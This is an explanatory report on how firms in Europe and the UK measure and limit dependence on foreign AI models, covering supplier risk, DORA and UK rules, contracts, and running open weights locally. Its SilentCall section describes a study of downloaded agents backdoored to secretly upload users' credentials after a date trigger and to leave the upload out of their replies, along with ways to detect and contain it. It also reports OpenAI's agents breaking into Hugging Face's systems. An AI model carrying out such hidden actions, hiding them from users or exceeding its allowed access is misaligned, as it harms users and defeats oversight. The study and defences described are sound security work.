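Open-weight models are the obvious alternative to US models, and many of the strongest are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the US government has considered restricting the use of Chinese open models in the US. If it asked allies to do the same, it could end up controlling both the UK's main supply of models and its fallback.

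## How do firms measure their dependence and plan for a cut-off?

A firm can measure its dependence on outside AI models by listing every process that calls one, recording who could stop each model, and working out how long each process could wait. It can then test replacements and rehearse the switch. EU law already requires banks and insurers to do much of this. After the June 2026 shutdown, several large European companies said they spread their work across suppliers from different countries but kept using American models.

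### Listing every call to a model

The easiest calls to find are those the firm's own programmers wrote, but others are inside software the firm bought. After the shutdown, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies review model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. An alias is a label such as "latest" that the supplier can point at any version, so a program may start using a new model that nobody at the firm chose. A vendor's software might also keep sending requests to a suspended model until the customer stops it.

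To find the AI services it uses, a firm can search its code and network records for suppliers' addresses and check its bills for subscriptions that employees bought. These searches miss calls to AI models that a software vendor makes from its own servers, so the firm also has to ask each vendor which models it uses and where they run. Departments that adopt AI separately can create what Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* calls "shadow dependencies", which a bank's central risk managers may not know about.

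The result might look like this for an invented insurer:

| Process | How it reaches the model | Developer's country | Host | Longest tolerable stop | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims letters | Direct API call | US | The developer's own servers | 1 day | A French model, tested in March |
| Customer chat | Inside bought call-centre software | US | A US cloud company's data centre in Ireland | 3 days | Staff answer by phone |
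| Fraud checks | Direct API call | US | A US cloud company's data centre in Germany | 1 hour | Older software that follows fixed rules |
| Marketing drafts | Employees' subscriptions | France | A French cloud company | 1 month | None needed |

One US order could stop the first three processes at once, even though they use different hosts and two of them run in Europe. The insurer has no contract with the developer of the model used in its customer chat, so it would depend on the call-centre vendor to tell it about a cut-off and find another model.

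The insurer should also record who owns it, because Anthropic's ownership rule could exclude it after a takeover, and which of its employees are foreign, because the June order covered foreign employees working in the United States. Greenberg Traurig suggests mapping which users, business units and countries have access to each model.

### Setting a time limit and testing a replacement

To set the longest stop it can tolerate, the firm can ask the people who run a process what would happen after an hour, a day and a week. Their answers need to allow for the backlog as well as the stop itself. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 claims letters a day and its staff can sort only 500 by hand. A 19-day cut-off would leave 28,500 letters unsorted. If the model could sort 4,000 a day once it returned, it could clear 2,000 old letters a day and would need about two more weeks to catch up.

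A replacement model's scores on public tests are a poor guide to how well it would sort this insurer's letters. The programmers should first adapt their instructions to the replacement. The insurer could then give both models 1,000 past letters that staff have already sorted correctly. If the current model misdirects 30 and the replacement 50, managers can decide whether to accept the extra errors for a few weeks or have staff check more of the answers. The programmers need to repeat the test when either model changes.

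The replacement must be able to handle the full workload, too, and a supplier may limit how many requests a new account can send.

A rehearsal tests parts of the plan that comparing answers can't. The insurer could block its main model for a few hours on a quiet day and record how long staff take to notice, who authorises the switch and when normal service resumes. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to keep records of when they suspended a model and what they used instead, and a rehearsal would show whether they can produce those records. Few firms seem to have tried this before June. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the company IO, said businesses had rarely stress-tested their dependence on AI models because they had little reason to.

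### Two suppliers under one government

A second supplier protects a firm much less if the same event can stop both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Now add a 1% yearly chance of a government order that stops both. The firm loses both suppliers if the order comes, or if it doesn't come and both fail anyway:

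0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04%.

That is about 26 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the order. The same invented figures give these results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every supplier |
|---|---|
| One supplier that the order can reach | 2.98% |
| Two suppliers that the order can reach | 1.04% |
| Three suppliers that the order can reach | 1.00% |
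| One supplier that the order can reach and one that it can't | 0.06% |

Adding a third supplier under the same government barely reduces the risk, while replacing the second supplier with one outside that government's power cuts it by about 94%. But the replacement must be outside that government's power at every stage, including hosting. An order that stops an American model may also stop a French model that runs on an American company's cloud.

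The calculation also understates the effect of the order, because two separate failures in one year may not overlap. If each lasted 19 days and began on a random date, they would overlap only about 10% of the time. Independent failures alone would then create about a 0.004% chance of losing both suppliers at once. The order would raise that chance to about 1%, roughly 250 times as high.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact chance of an order. Even a 0.1% chance would more than triple the risk of losing both suppliers in a year.

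The same problem affects whole industries. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that an outage at one major AI provider could affect many banks at once, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*. Even if each bank has a sensible backup plan, they might all plan to switch to the same second supplier, which might not have enough capacity for all of them.

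### Registers and exit plans under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to a supplier's contract supplement, BIT's *DORA Addendum*. DORA's rules on outside technology services should normally cover a hosted model, though the act isn't specifically about AI.

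The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for such services. The register must separate services that support "critical or important functions" from the rest. The firm must report on new contracts at least once a year and show supervisors the full register if they ask. Elvinger Hoss (2025), a law firm, lists the EU regulation that sets standard templates for the register.

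*Article 28*, a question-and-answer page from the European Banking Authority, refers to individual fields in those templates, apparently including one for the country whose law governs the contract. A different country's government may be able to stop the service. For example, a bank might buy a US model from an Irish subsidiary under Irish law and still lose access because of a US government order.

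Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm covered by DORA must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it would be relying too much on one supplier or several "closely connected" ones. This is DORA's nearest equivalent to the shared-cause calculation. But two rival American developers aren't obviously "closely connected" just because they answer to the same government, so a firm could meet the rule and still overlook the risk they share. DORA also requires firms that buy from outside the EU to consider how effectively the law is enforced in the supplier's country.

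For critical or important functions, the firm must also have an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them or bringing the work in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse, and the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to its clients. Maintaining that quality is hard if the model is much better than any alternative, so a bank might have to keep the process simple enough for a weaker model to take over.

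DORA also lets European supervisors demand information from technology suppliers they designate as critical, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that doesn't cooperate faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, which adds up to at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. Supervisors can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the authorities there don't object. They could therefore press an American company to improve its continuity plans, but they couldn't overrule a US order to stop serving Europe.

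### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial stability. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector.

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), these suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. National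 Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* compares the regime with DORA, under which European authorities had by then designated 19 suppliers.

The Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that the financial sector couldn't do without. When the committee welcomed the first four designations, it said that the government might also need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*).

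Designating a cloud company already brings regulators closer to the models it hosts. But if a developer withdrew its model, the cloud company could have no replacement to offer, even if its own systems were working perfectly.

### What central banks said in 2026

In July the European Central Bank gave euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyber threats. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, warned that such attacks could spread through shared software and technology providers, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). Both were mainly concerned with attackers using AI rather than banks losing access to it.

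By November the ECB was writing about dependence more directly. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that increase operational risk for companies and public authorities. A research paper published with the review found that shared AI technology could expose financial firms to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. The paper called for better data on how firms use AI and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

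CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that the ECB also thinks large suppliers can make banks more resilient, because these suppliers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cybersecurity and know how to use them. But they tend to be based outside the EU. About one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. That figure covers technology suppliers of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often AI models fail.

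### What a contract can and cannot do

A notice period protects a customer from the supplier's own decisions, but not necessarily from a government's. OpenAI had to give Cursor the notice specified in their contract, whereas Anthropic's customers got none in June because a government order set the timing. DORA requires contracts to include minimum notice periods but doesn't set their length. A firm can choose a length based on how long moving a process took in its rehearsal. If the move takes 90 days and the contract gives 60, the firm has to cover the other 30 another way.

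For critical or important functions, DORA also requires the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the customer moves, and to report anything that might seriously affect its ability to deliver. These terms would help a bank whose supplier wanted to end the contract, but they would have helped much less in June, when continuing the service would have broken the order.

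Version pinning lets a customer keep using one dated version of a model when the supplier releases another. This keeps test results relevant for longer and gives the customer time to check the new version. The supplier can still retire the old version unless the contract prevents it, and a pinned version may keep flaws that the new one fixes.

A customer could also ask the supplier to deposit the model's weights with an escrow agent, a third party that would release them if the supplier went bankrupt. The customer would still need the hardware, software and expertise to run the model. DORA guarantees firms access to their own data if a supplier becomes insolvent, but it doesn't mention model weights.

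A deposit would provide little protection against export controls. The June order required a licence to transfer the models to any foreign person, so releasing the weights to a European bank might have needed one. Washington might find it harder to block the release of a copy already in Europe, but the developer would have to be willing and legally able to put it there.

Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. These clauses often cover government orders, and a separate clause may let the supplier suspend service to comply with the law. A customer can still ask for immediate notice, a refund of prepaid fees, relief from minimum payments and the right to end the contract without penalty. These terms would reduce the harm from a cut-off but would not make one less likely.

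Large customers may get better terms than small ones. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, the technology services company Capgemini said that most AI providers were adapting their products to go beyond remote access because the European market was too large to lose, but that this work was unfinished.

### What European firms did after June 2026

At a conference soon after the shutdown, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies already used a mix of US, Chinese and European models. Siemens uses DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside other US and European models. ChapsVision, which has won government contracts to replace the US company Palantir, uses models from Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It described sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready if a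 supplier cuts off an important service.

Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Companies that use several suppliers have some protection against an order from any one government. But a company can use a different model for each job and still have no replacement for any of them. None of the four companies is reported to have said how much work it could move to another supplier, or how quickly.

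Their statements are also weak evidence that the shutdown changed anything, because the companies said they already used several suppliers. Reuters reports that the restrictions were pushing major European companies to spread the risk faster, but it names none that dropped a US model as a result. France's Thales and Spain's Telefónica had both signed cloud agreements with Google in May. Raconteur cites these deals as evidence that European companies resist buying local technology, but the deals show only what the two companies wanted before the shutdown.

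Some of the companies that commented have products to sell. Orange, which offers infrastructure that can run open models, said the shutdown had made clear how important it was for Europe to have AI "that will never be switched off on a whim". Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, called Europe's open models "not impressive" and said the only open models left worth considering were Chinese.

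The software company SAP wrote in June that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable", and that European companies should prioritize adopting AI quickly. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research told Raconteur that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty, although their concern was growing. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that companies with valuable trade secrets took the issue more seriously. He thought this was probably a major reason the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought a stake in Mistral.

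### When accepting the dependence makes sense

A firm may be right to depend on a foreign model if the model is worth more to it than the expected loss from a cut-off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a foreign model earns an insurer £600,000 a year more than the best model that no foreign government could stop. A cut-off would cost the insurer £2 million, and it puts the chance of one at 5% a year. The expected loss is

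5% × £2 million = £100,000 a year,

so the foreign model is still £500,000 a year better. The chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 30% a year before the insurer did better with the weaker model.

The insurer could also keep the foreign model and pay for a standby, if the standby costs less than the loss it would prevent in an average year. Either way, the insurer still uses the foreign model.

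A tested standby also puts a customer in a better position to negotiate, even if no cut-off ever happens, because the customer can really leave. Moody's warned that a few dominant AI companies could gain power over the prices banks pay, and suggested working with several providers or using open models. A bank can only use this advantage if there are enough rival suppliers. In November, techUK, a technology trade association, published a paper on greater competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud computing, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

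Arthur Mensch, co-founder of Mistral, argues against accepting dependence. He warns that the owners of closed models can raise prices, retire versions and cut off access without notice, and says Europe should pay for its own models, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. Mistral would gain if Europe followed his advice. The trade body CCIA Europe, whose members are mostly American, has the opposite interest. Research it commissioned put the cost of sovereign AI for the EU at €115 billion over ten years, while the EU's own upper estimate was €18 billion. A single firm can't decide whether Europe spends that money, so it has to choose among the models available now.

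Expected loss is a poor guide if one cut-off could ruin the firm. A small company with £500,000 in reserves couldn't survive the insurer's £2 million loss, even if the average result over many years looked good. It would have to arrange a standby or keep the model out of any process it couldn't run by hand.

Expected loss, as calculated here, also includes only the firm's own losses. If a bank couldn't process payments for a week, its customers and other banks would suffer losses too, and the bank wouldn't cover all of them. A bank that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on a fallback, which is a good reason for regulators to require exit plans even from banks that would rather accept the risk.

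## Does running a model on one's own machines remove the risks?

An organisation that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines protects that copy from remote cut-off and can keep its prompts on its own systems. This does not protect it from behaviour already in the weights, and it still depends on others for chips and future models. But it can limit the harm a backdoor could do, even without finding the trigger, by restricting what the model can access.

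### What a local copy changes

After publishing a model's weights, a developer has no technical way to reach other people's copies. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observes that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that a privately hosted model sends no data back to the developer, and that the developer can't change or retire a model someone else is running.

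The developer also can't repair that copy, so if someone discovers a flaw, the organisation has to hear about it and install a corrected version itself. Prompts stay private only if all the surrounding software is local too. A web search tool, for example, may send parts of a confidential document to an outside company.

Licences can still limit how people use the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking as "restricted use" and the later Kimi K2.6 as "unrestricted". If a customer breaks the licence, the developer can sue but can't shut off the customer's copy of the model. A government can also ban its own departments from using a model, as the US defence law does with DeepSeek's.

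### A hidden command in a downloaded agent

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on other systems. In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues tested what the publisher of a downloadable agent could hide in it. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to do software work through tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out.

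The agents worked normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, they usually issued the command the user needed and a second that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside storage address. For safety, the researchers used an address that didn't exist.

The agents issued the hidden command in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers showed the original Qwen models the same command and its result, those models mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies. The altered agents had learned to omit it because the replies in their training examples never mentioned it. A user who relied on the agent's account of its work would not have noticed the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each command at first and then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps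 getting things right.

Standard safety and factual tests didn't separate the altered agents from clean ones with otherwise identical training. Three other methods did:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The commands | Caught every upload; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands | All the malicious commands were the same |
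| Ask ordinary questions with the randomness turned up | The weights | Altered agents issued the hidden command in 2% to 4% of answers at the highest setting; clean ones never did | The researchers already knew which command to look for |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | The original model and a clean one trained the same way | The altered agents' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far | A publisher may misstate how it trained the model |

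The first method works in two stages. A small classifier rates every command in about 4 milliseconds. On its own, it caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The researchers passed the commands it rated critical to a second model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the command. This cut the false alarm rate to 1.73% and added about half a second per command on average. For an agent that issues 2,000 legitimate commands a day, false alarms would fall from about 327 a day to about 35. When the researchers used a smaller second model, it let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

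The classifier's training data did not include the upload command, which is encouraging. But the 100% detection rate is for only one attack, tried in many conversations, and a subtler theft might look more like ordinary work. The tests also covered only one trigger and one family of models.

The second method needs few prompts. Extra randomness makes a model choose unlikely words more often, so the hidden command sometimes appears without its trigger. If it appears in 2% of answers, about 150 ordinary prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An inspector who didn't know the command would need software to recognise suspicious commands. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their classifier for this, but they haven't tested it on other hidden commands.

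### Limiting what the model can do

A hidden upload causes no harm until software carries it out, so an organisation can limit the agent's actions without knowing what might trigger them.

The simplest limit is to block all outbound connections from the machine except those to addresses the work requires. This would have stopped the SilentCall upload if the rule was specific enough. The upload used Amazon's storage service, so an organisation that allowed all traffic to that service because it kept its own files there would have let the credentials out.

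Blocking connections doesn't stop an agent from damaging files inside the network, so it also needs narrow permissions. An agent that summarises letters for a tax office has to read letters and save summaries, but it doesn't need staff passwords, a command line or the ability to delete anything. If it must log in to another system, the office can give it a separate account with few rights and credentials that soon expire, so that a thief would gain little from stealing them.

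Some actions still need review. Software can check routine commands, while a person approves payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The reviewer should see the command itself, as recorded by software outside the model, because the agent's summary may leave something out. The false-alarm rate also matters, because one person could look into 35 alerts a day but would probably start approving them unread if there were 327.

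These limits protect much less against harm in the work the organisation asked for, such as a security hole planted in a program. Code from the model therefore needs the same review and testing as code from an outside contractor. Slanted advice is harder to catch because firewalls cannot detect it.

### What a signature proves

An organisation should also check where its model file came from. If the developer has signed the weights with its secret key, the signature no longer matches once an intruder changes even one of them. Checking the signature protects customers from altered copies on other websites and from tampering during the download.

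A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file. It doesn't show how the model behaves, because the signing software treats the weights as a string of numbers and never runs the model. It would sign a SilentCall agent just as it would a clean one. The signature would be valid even if the developer was dishonest or had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

Many people run copies of a model that third parties have compressed to fit smaller machines. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes these copies could add a backdoor as easily as the original publisher. The developer's signature doesn't cover a compressed copy, because compression changes the model's numbers. An organisation can avoid this risk by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself. It should also choose a file format that holds only numbers, since some older formats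 can run program code when software opens them.

### How far behind open models are

A local copy is useful as a fallback only if the model is good enough. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on narrower skills:

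| Published | Measured by | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The table mixes different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has doubled in a year. By AISI's own tests, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in cybersecurity through most of 2025. In July, AISI found that on short tasks GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open models would match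 the large jump that closed models had made in April.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would lower their scores and make the gap look larger.

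A gap of a few months matters little for sorting letters but could matter a great deal for defending a network against attackers with newer models. The gap also widens if the organisation can't get a replacement, so a copy that starts four months behind will be about 16 months behind a year later.

### The hardware and its cost

The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many weights it has and how precisely the computer stores them:

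memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds only a small part of that:

| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips at 16 bits |
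|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (the larger SilentCall agent) | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 25 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 18 | 70 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai both have models near or above 1 trillion weights. It adds that Chinese developers often design models to use only a small fraction of their weights for any task. This saves computation, but the machine still has to keep all the weights available.

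Chips usually come in servers of eight, so Kimi K3 would need three servers at 4 bits. In an example with invented prices, if each server cost £300,000 and lasted four years, the hardware would cost £225,000 a year. If electricity, space and engineers together cost another £225,000, the total would be £450,000 a year, whether the machines were busy or idle. An insurer that expected to lose £100,000 a year from cut-offs would be paying four and a half times that amount for a standby.

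A cheaper plan is to store the weights, test them on rented machines and rent again during a cut-off. The compressed Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But other customers might want the same machines on the same day, so the insurer would have to reserve some in advance. The insurer would also depend on the cloud company that owned them.

Cost alone rarely justifies buying the hardware, because hosted open models are already cheap. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used the developers' advertised prices. A customer would have to send its prompts to the Chinese companies to get those prices for the two Chinese models, and another host might charge more.

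A European ministry that runs a model on its own Nvidia chips still depends on the United States for hardware. If Washington restricted further sales, the chips would keep working, but the ministry might be unable to replace or add to them. Huawei makes alternatives, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek are working with it on systems that use its chips. A ministry that bought Huawei chips to run a Chinese model would depend on China for both.

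### Chinese weights as a fallback

The case for Chinese weights as a fallback for American services is that they are available now, cheap and close to the frontier. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories supply nearly all current open language models. In The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, the investor Xiaoyin Qu argues that companies could run these models on their own chips, train them further on their own data and keep control. Reiners thinks European fears of an American kill switch are overblown, but still expects such models to be hard to resist.

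Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The Decoder replies that Europe would only be exchanging dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, since Chinese developers could change their licences or withhold their best models. Events since then support that warning. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that exporting the weights of a large model would need a licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

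- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others exceed the second.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls exempt access through APIs, websites and apps. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can cut them off, but those who chose downloads for security might be unable to download the next version. Weights that are already public would stay outside the controls.

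China may apply the rules lightly. Its commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state media saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open release abroad. The consultation closed on 15 November, and five days later a law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), described the scope of the controls as unsettled. Alibaba has released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The company had also kept a top model closed in April, apparently for business reasons, so the draft rules may not be the cause.

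The US government can also delay the next Chinese release. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA cites a Reuters source who said this could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

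### Restrictions Washington has considered

The US government has also weighed restrictions on the use of Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off US access to them without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Another proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the White House's framework for testing new models expressly exempts open models once they are public.

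By 18 November 2026, US officials had imposed no general restriction. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce on downloaded copies. Liability would be easier to enforce because it would fall on cloud companies. A European firm that used Kimi through an American cloud could then lose access, while one running its own copy would be unaffected unless its own government adopted similar rules.

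### Open models from elsewhere

American companies also publish weights, as Meta does for Muse Glimmer and Nvidia does for Nemotron. A downloaded American model is as hard to switch off as a Chinese one, so it also protects against a sudden cut-off, but not against the company deciding to stop publishing weights.

Buyers have less choice outside the two countries. France's Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion weights and a licence that permits commercial use. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 340 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one eight-chip server. Mistral and Canada's Cohere also install some of their closed models on customers' machines. The service then runs locally, but the customer has to negotiate what it may inspect and what happens when the contract ends.

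Buyers should also ask what a model was built from. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, and NDTV reports that Composer 2, a model from the American maker of Cursor, builds on a version of Kimi. Any hidden behaviour in the original weights could have carried over to the new model.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights, in September 2025. They also published their training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, so inspectors can examine the data as well as the weights, which they can't do with most open-weight models. Apertus is much weaker than Kimi K3, but it may be good enough to sort letters, and a compressed copy fits on a single chip.
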